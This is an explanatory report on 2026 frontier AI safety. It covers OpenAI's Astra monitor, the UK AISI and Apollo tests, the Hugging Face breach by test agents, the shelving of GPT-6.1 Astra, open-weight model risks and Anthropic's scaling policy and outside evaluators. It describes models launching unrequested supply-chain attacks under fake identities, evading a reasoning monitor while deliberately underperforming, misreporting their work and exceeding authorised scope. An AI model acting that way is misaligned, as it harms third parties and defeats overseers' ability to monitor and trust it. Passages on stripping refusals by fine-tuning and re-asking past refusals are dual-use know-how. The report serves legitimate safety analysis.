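OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor has gaps. It runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It doesn't cover one of OpenAI's older programming interfaces, and it can't automatically pause some requests on the newer one. OpenAI also warned that the monitor might interrupt legitimate work. The company hasn't given a detection rate for the version that monitors customers' agents. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, could not complete its tests of how well Astra's behaviour can be monitored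 during long tasks.

The last layer is restricted access. The public version helps review and patch code but refuses to write exploits that demonstrate a flaw, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* explains. In OpenAI's tests, the public version completed 2.4 per cent of requests for such exploits, compared with 92 per cent for customers approved through Daybreak Blue. The restriction also affects defenders who haven't been approved. OpenAI acknowledged that this would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

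### The UK's simulated supply-chain attacks

OpenAI considers the model's own good behaviour the main protection against unauthorised actions, with monitoring as a backup. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its task in most published tests, but UK AISI reported an important exception on 28 September. Its researchers gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra sometimes responded with a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in a component that other people's software relies on. It invented identities to deceive developers and made useful contributions to win their trust before trying to slip in the malicious code.

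The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra carried out these attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table compares this result with the other tests.

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a blocked command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
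| Works around a warning or access error | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks planted targets outside its task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsifies data in simulated research | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completes an unrequested supply-chain attack | UK AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

According to earlier figures from the British tests, included in the system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Clear instructions helped a great deal, but customers often forget to forbid things they assume nobody would do. Astra often asked for permission before certain actions, but in 27 per cent of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

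These results describe the model without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which the testers had switched off. The public version would probably have refused such a hacking exercise at the start, and the monitor might have stopped an agent that began attacking strangers' software. The 29.2 per cent figure therefore does not measure the chance that a customer's agent will attack someone. Testers switch the classifiers off because they cannot learn what the model could or would do from a blocked request. OpenAI gave the same reason for an earlier British test of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the institute disabled the classifiers "to measure underlying capability".

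The result still matters to the safety argument, because the other safeguards have to compensate if the model's behaviour is less reliable than OpenAI's tests suggested. It also matters when approved security testers use Astra with looser restrictions and when OpenAI's staff run evaluations without classifiers.

Astra often reasoned that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it knew that nothing was real, the test would be weak evidence of how it would behave on real networks. The same doubt applies to the good results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks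 Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that good behaviour in the tested settings doesn't establish that Astra will respect limits everywhere.

### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

Models like Astra write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read it for signs of a harmful plan. This works only if the model needs to write its plans down and doesn't disguise them, and OpenAI found that both conditions had weakened.

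To test how well Astra could control its reasoning, researchers gave it rules about what to write. In one example, they asked a question and told the model to think about something else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer, while earlier models kept reasoning about the question. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such rules 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI found a similar rise on its own test, from 48 to 93 per cent. It also estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

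OpenAI then told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught. Astra escaped a monitor of its reasoning about nine times in ten, while GPT-5.6 Sol almost never did. If Astra tried this covertly, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Monitors that could also see Astra's actions did much better against obvious attacks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that require long written reasoning should remain easier to monitor.

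OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline as one of seven main points about the release. This made it much easier to find than Anthropic's disclosure of Fable 5's hidden limits, which appeared on page 13 of a system card. On 9 September OpenAI revised Astra's system card to stress that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable elsewhere.

OpenAI's disclosure of bad news is a reason to trust its reporting somewhat more. A company that only wanted to reassure customers would have left this out, and the details let other researchers check the finding. But OpenAI had less to lose by disclosing it because UK AISI had found some of the same changes and could have reported them. Readers also cannot know whether OpenAI found anything else that it did not disclose.

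The disclosure should also lower confidence in OpenAI's evidence that Astra seriously misbehaves less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. OpenAI identified misbehaviour partly by judging the models' reasoning, so if Astra writes down less that is incriminating, some of the improvement could come from missed cases. Missed cases are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the most destructive actions would probably show up anyway. A reader can reasonably trust OpenAI more for admitting the problem, even while trusting its monitor less.

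### Whether safeguards would have stopped the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Those that joined seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

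OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the testing. On 1 September it wrote that, "based on retrospective testing", it believed those safeguards would have prevented the attack. It gave no method or data. A convincing test would replay the agents' recorded steps through the July versions of the classifiers and report when they would have stopped each agent. Because there were 700 agents, a safeguard that stopped 99 per cent of them would still have let seven continue.

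The claim is plausible, because the test asked agents to develop exploits and OpenAI's classifiers are meant to block that work. But the classifiers might have prevented the attack by making the test impossible to run. That would somewhat reassure a customer worried about an ordinary agent, but it would do little for a company like Hugging Face, which was attacked from inside OpenAI's research environment. Staff there will sometimes need to turn the safeguards off again, so such a company's protection depends on how well OpenAI isolates and monitors those tests. OpenAI has since strengthened both isolation and monitoring. An outside investigator with the July logs could check the claim about the safeguards.

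### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

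Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than a promise to be careful. Just before its developer conference, the company gave up a product it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Still, withholding it also partly served OpenAI's commercial interest, because customers don't want an agent that misreports its work. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

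Outsiders also can't tell from the decision how bad a test result must be to stop a release, only that some results are bad enough. OpenAI released the original Astra even though the model worked around warnings in 19 per cent of runs in one test. It hasn't published the equivalent result for GPT-6.1, so outsiders don't know whether the new model was much worse or OpenAI had become stricter after a difficult summer.

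Press reports differ on whether OpenAI shelved the model or cancelled it, and by early October the company had apparently not announced a new date or said whether it would retrain the model. Meanwhile, on 29 September, OpenAI gave the original Astra more independence by launching dots, agents that run continuously and handle a user's email, messages and recurring work. In OpenAI's tests, dots committed no severe breaches but sometimes went moderately beyond their instructions, for example by carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. This happened in 8.6 per cent of runs with five other tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 per cent of runs with ten.

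## Open-weight models that no provider can restrict after release

OpenAI could keep GPT-6.1 Astra from the public because nobody else had its weights. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that control, because anyone can then run the model and fine-tune it (train it further) on their own examples. OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before releasing the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's researchers tried to make it good at biological and cyber attacks.

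### Which safeguards survive the release

Most of the safeguards on Fable 5 and Astra work only because every request passes through the provider's servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that people who hold the weights can easily disable any safeguard that sits outside the model. A developer can still publish a classifier alongside its model. This helps businesses that want to protect their own customers, but an attacker has no reason to run it.

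| Safeguard | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Classifiers and fallbacks | Users can run the model without them |
| Monitoring | The developer receives no logs |
| Account bans and verified access | Users don't need an account |
| Patches and recall | Old copies keep working |
| Refusal training | It stays in the model until someone trains it out |
| Filtered training data | The gap in knowledge stays in the model and is harder to undo |

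In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to withdraw the update and go back to an earlier version. It couldn't have withdrawn downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but someone who wants to remove it can do so quickly. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Developers can keep the usual protections on the versions they host, and download sites can take down harmful variants, but neither step affects copies on private computers.

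### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated misuse by measuring how often the released model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a determined attacker will modify the model first, so the test should be run on a modified version. The researchers, all at OpenAI, therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

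OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with a little adjustment it lost none of its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions. In early experiments it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they used o3, another OpenAI model, to insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

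For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver has to break into a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model could browse the web during training, so they blocked every site they could find that contained solutions.

| Test | Result for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Above the expert score of about 20% |
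| Obscure laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | Above 63%, a score that four in five experts don't exceed, but below the 80% that experts reach by majority vote |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Below the median expert score of 42% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Below 36.4%, a score that four in five experts don't exceed |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | 3 percentage points below o3 |
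| Five simulated network attacks | None completed |

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level of its safety framework in both fields. Because the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did no better than o3, the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model was also below High.

The cyber training made almost no difference. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, so removing refusals didn't help. Web searches helped it make progress only 4 per cent of the time. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. These results are reassuring about gpt-oss but much less so about its successors, because developers are working hard to fix those weaknesses in all their models.

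The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but on most tests another open model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. The comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, since the researchers didn't fine-tune the other models for harm, and doing so might have raised their scores too.

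### What the outside reviewers objected to

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting because answers to the existing one might have leaked into the model's training data. It declined to repeat every test with a set-up that picks the best of several attempts, saying it expected little extra gain.

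The reviewers examined OpenAI's work but didn't redo the fine-tuning, which OpenAI said would have taken too many resources. SecureBio ran its own biology tests on the fine-tuned model, which on average scored about as well as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

The most serious objection came from METR (2025). OpenAI had not published clear criteria for rating a model High, so outsiders could check how gpt-oss scored but not whether those scores were low enough. OpenAI told METR that it had set biology thresholds in advance, but it didn't reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. This mattered because o3, the model used as the comparison for gpt-oss, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. Its below-High rating therefore depended heavily on the fourth, which covered errors in published laboratory procedures. One recommendation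 was to stop using that test for the decision because it represented real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI rejected it.

METR also worked within tight limits. OpenAI considered only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The threat model didn't cover the possibility that a biotechnology start-up would retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and then publish the retrained model, which others could misuse. METR signed a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an early draft of the paper, but it said its conclusions hadn't changed.

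Even so, OpenAI measured the risk of an altered model before release, published the results, and let outsiders criticise the method while the company could still change it. But OpenAI alone decided whether to release the model, based on thresholds that nobody outside the company could examine.

### Safeguards built into the weights

If attackers can remove any safeguard added around a model, a developer can try to make the model itself less useful to them. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets, but this apparently had little effect. On biology tests, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way.

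O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had more success with a broader filter. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats, then flagged any training document containing at least two of those terms. In one version, a small classifier screened the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The strictest version removed everything flagged, about 8 per cent of the documents used in the main stage of training. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

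The researchers trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. On the harder form of their biothreat test, where a model has to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering did not affect their general knowledge.

The filtered models also resisted retraining. Developers more often try to suppress dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it, but attackers can usually recover it within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. (Each step adjusts the model's weights using a small batch of text.) The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, because an attacker has to teach a model from the beginning if it never learned the material. Unrelated training on Wikipedia articles didn't weaken this resistance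 either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the main obstacle would be getting good training material, since the harmless stand-in they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000. Nobody knows how well the safeguard would stop an attacker who already had the right documents.

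An attacker with the right documents may not need to retrain the model. When the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, so the two methods work better together, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the documents could read them without the model. A novice might still need help to understand them, though, and Casper and colleagues knew of no test of how useful a model without this knowledge would be on complex real-world tasks if it had a search tool.

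The experiment was also small. The models had 6.9 billion weights, couldn't hold a conversation, and answered only multiple-choice questions about a harmless proxy for weapons knowledge.

In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues write that filtering seems to work when a developer removes an entire scientific field, but not when the aim is to stop a model from being abusive or complying with harmful requests. It's unclear whether it can work in cybersecurity, where attacking a system takes much the same knowledge as defending it. A model that knew nothing about software flaws would be a poor programming assistant. They also list ways to alter a model that researchers have yet to test properly against these defences, such as merging it with another model or deleting some of its weights. They write that an attacker can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data.

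### Marginal risk

Since no safeguard can make an open-weight model harmless, OpenAI put more weight than it had for earlier releases on how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers already had. Researchers call this the marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The harm without the release depends on what other developers do. Suppose that a model would add an amount of harm, h, each month, and that another developer will publish an equally capable model after T months. If the release doesn't change anyone else's plans, then:

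marginal risk ≈ h × T

For gpt-oss, T was close to zero in biology. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI found them already competitive with its fine-tuned model. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026, both h and T would have been much larger.

Marginal risk is a sensible measure for one release but a poor one for a series. If ten developers in turn each raise the best open model's score on a test of dangerous abilities by three points, each can truthfully say that its own release made little difference, even though together they have raised the score by 30 points. Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks has the same weakness. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged this problem with marginal risk and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. For OpenAI, that means using the High threshold, which is why METR wanted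 the criteria made public.

The result also depends on which existing models count as the baseline. An attacker could already jailbreak a hosted model, but the provider might notice and close the account. An open-weight model with the same abilities would still add some risk because no provider monitors its use. It may also be much cheaper to run.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The value of T depends on how quickly open-weight developers catch up. Britain's AISI published its first estimate of this lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that performed about as well. The lag is the time between the release of the closed model and that of the open-weight model that matches it.

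On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On a longer simulated attack against a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in most of its 2025 tests.

DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind the best closed models on the short tasks. But it did worse on the network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. DeepSeek's lag on that test was therefore more than seven months, and AISI's headline range applies only to the best open model. AISI gives the network attack less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind.

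These figures cover only cybersecurity, and AISI warned against applying them to other abilities. A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability, which can grow much larger if closed models suddenly improve, even while open models remain five months behind. AISI observed such a jump in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and said it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would match it as quickly.

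### Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, an equivalent would appear between early August and early November 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Andrew Strait, a senior official at AISI, estimated in June that the lag was five to seven months and warned that open models could soon have abilities like those of Mythos.

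Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight candidate in the summer's government tests. CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart tested it together in July, before Moonshot released the weights. The table also uses figures from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
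| Flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

By these results, Kimi K3 did not match the models that Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting. It may not even have matched Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback, which scored about 40 per cent on ExploitBench, though the two test set-ups may have differed.

However, Kimi K3 completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts. An attacker needs only one success, and with a 10 per cent chance on each attempt, seven independent attempts give better than even odds of getting it. The simulated network had no defenders or alarms, and the testers gave the model its initial access, so an attack on a well-protected company would be much less likely to succeed.

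The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at other work. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Fable 5. If that is true, Fable 5's classifiers would have kept most advanced hacking answers out of the copied material. This is speculative, but it would mean that safeguards on hosted models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open models, a benefit that critics of those safeguards rarely consider. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, offers the simpler explanation that open models sometimes generalise less well than their test scores imply. Anthropic competes with open models, but the lower results on long attacks fit Clark's explanation.

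### What developers publish about misuse

OpenAI reported that it fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm before releasing it. Casper and colleagues knew of no other developer of a frontier open-weight model, in China, Europe or the United States, that had reported doing the same. Their survey mostly covers models from 2025, so some developers of newer models may have done better.

Other published tests are less demanding. In their reports on Llama 3 and Gemma, Meta and Google estimated misuse from how often the released models refused requests. Meta and other developers had also mentioned filtering harmful material out of training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none of them explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked that the filtering worked.

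The government tests give some idea of how well DeepSeek's and Moonshot's safeguards work. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the British testers got past its refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. These results cover only cybersecurity, and the testers didn't fine-tune either model to find out how much worse it could get.

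Customers of open-weight models get little information about misuse, but most of them don't need it to decide whether a model suits their work, because they can test the model themselves. The people who need the information are those who could be attacked by someone using the model.

### The case for open weights

People who run an open-weight model themselves don't have to trust its developer to keep serving the same model. They know which version they have and can use it for years. The developer can't quietly replace it with a weaker model or add a hidden limit for selected customers, and an order like the one that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 wouldn't stop their copy from working.

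After the anger over Fable 5's hidden limits, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that people need "intelligence that we can trust, that we can modify, and that we can control". He doubts that one private company will keep control of a technology this powerful, and expects governments to want either to control it or to see it open. He considers the open outcome much safer. Lambert builds open models, so he has a stake in the argument, but the events of June support his concern about relying on a few companies and one government.

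Openness also helps with safety. Outside researchers can study the internals of an open-weight model, which they can't do with Claude or GPT-6 Astra, and the British institute's work on understanding models partly depends on access to weights. Small security firms can use an open model without applying for verified access. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, The Decoder reported. Open models are also cheaper. At the developers' listed prices, one long run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lower prices make it much more affordable to test one's own systems, but also to attack someone else's.

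Having a model's weights doesn't reveal what data the developer used or whether the model contains a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Casper and colleagues warn that models which pass through many hands are more exposed to this kind of tampering. Many people also use open-weight models through hosting services, which can change the models. Gao and colleagues tested services offering Llama models and found that some had apparently changed them. Customers of these services have to trust the provider, but unlike customers of a closed model, they can compare the service's answers with the original model's.

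### The case for restriction

A developer can host a model first and publish its weights later, but can't take the weights back once they are published. This is a strong reason to wait when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's researchers knew that their tests of gpt-oss might have missed something. For example, they had no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software to train it on, and they used fairly simple tools. If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than it appeared in testing, the provider can tighten its safeguards the same day.

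The people at risk also differ from the people who benefit. A hospital that never uses AI could still be attacked by someone running an open-weight model, and it can't protect itself by choosing a more trustworthy provider. Freeing users from the developer's control is a good answer to the trust problem in the previous cases, but it doesn't protect third parties, because attackers get the same freedom.

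Restriction also gives defenders time to fix their software, though probably too little for the volunteers who maintain open-source projects. Even if another company publishes a similar model half a year later, businesses can use those months to patch the most widely used systems. An advocate of openness could object that one company's restraint achieves little in that case, but the objection supports publishing only once T is close to zero.

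The case for openness is strongest for models like gpt-oss, which added little to what was already available, and weakest for a model much more capable of causing harm than any open one. For models in between, a developer can stage the release by first offering the model to a limited group or as a hosted service, then publishing the weights only after seeing how people use it. Casper and colleagues looked at technical ways to share part of a model, such as keeping some of its layers on the developer's servers. These methods are slow, and attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing part.

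Staging helps only if the developer leaves enough time to act on what it learns. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI released the joint assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline. TechInformed reported that Moonshot then published the weights under its own licence.

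## Anthropic's promises to hold back models and who checks them

Moonshot alone decided how long to wait before publishing Kimi K3's weights. Companies that keep their weights private also decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to sell, and several have promised to hold back a model that isn't. Anthropic made an early promise of this kind in September 2023. It later weakened that promise, then invited outsiders to check its work, and on 30 November 2026 it announced that it was delaying its next model.

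### The Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic made the promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic would test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the results would determine the model's level. If the safeguards for that level weren't ready, the company would pause until they were. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes the policy as the first of its kind, and other leading developers soon wrote their own.

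In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it had a model at ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, the policy described the abilities that would require ASL-4 only in general terms, without the early-warning tests Anthropic had promised to specify. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 version was "outdated". Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF but didn't flag it in the main version history on its website.

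In another revision, in spring 2025, Anthropic promised new security protections before releasing any model that could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or that made AI development accelerate too quickly, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models, and on roadmaps of planned safety work.

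The argument for the change is based on competition. If the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, those less careful companies will produce similar models at about the same time. The careful developer may also lose influence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which it adopts responsible practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. But thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company doesn't have to lead the field to set an example.

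Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, made a more general argument for letting companies revise their commitments. He compared early safety commitments to the rough first version of a product. He argued that proper research on AI risks could take decades, so companies should try out imperfect rules and improve them. He suggested that critics focus less on gaps in the reasoning and more on how often companies revise their rules and whether they resolve the open questions.

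This is a good defence of replacing a poor test for biological risk with a better one, but a weaker defence of removing the pause, because Anthropic did not remove it on evidence that pauses fail to reduce risk. Anthropic may also rarely have the significant lead that would now oblige it to stop. Amodei himself says that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

### Why a promise that its maker can rewrite is weak

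A company can escape a published promise by secretly breaking it or openly changing it. Suppose that keeping the promise would cost the company C, that outsiders would discover a secret breach with probability p, that discovery would cost the company L, and that openly rewriting the promise would cost R. A company that cared only about money would keep the promise if both of these were true:

C < p × L

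C < R

If a delay would cost the company $200 million in sales and rewriting its promise would cost $20 million in lost goodwill (both figures are invented), the company rewrites the promise, no matter how good outsiders are at catching secret breaches.

Publication raises R, because readers can compare versions and object. Outside inspection raises p. A legal penalty raises L, and if the promise is also a legal duty, the company can't rewrite it alone. A company can also make a promise more credible by giving something up in advance, since a company that didn't mean it would be less willing to do so.

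Real companies have motives besides money. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By then the pledge to pause was gone, so the company may sometimes hold back models without one, but customers and the public can't predict when it will.

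### Embedded evaluators

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a way to raise p. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. Amodei's other two steps, common limits among companies in democratic countries and then a global agreement, depend on others.

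Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Negotiations followed, and *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications as of 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions.

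On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms with METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

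Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will see less than METR but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

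Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Withholding customer data protects privacy, but it also limits what METR can learn about the restrictions customers complain about. An evaluator could confirm that Anthropic's software is designed to show a notice with every fallback, but it would be hard to count how many fallbacks were mistakes without reading the flagged conversations.

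Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for risk assessments, though AI companies provide access and computing credits. It is funded by donations, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR therefore doesn't rely on Anthropic's money, though it still needs Anthropic to give it access.

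An evaluator in that position might soften its criticism to keep its access. Some evidence suggests METR hasn't. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

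UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident inspectors in large banks. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, and they work for an agency that can order the bank to change its practices. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent evaluations, broad access and protection against retaliation.

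### METR's review of how fast Anthropic is progressing

METR published its most revealing report on Anthropic on 5 November. The work began before the embedding deal and was separate from it, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from using AI. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

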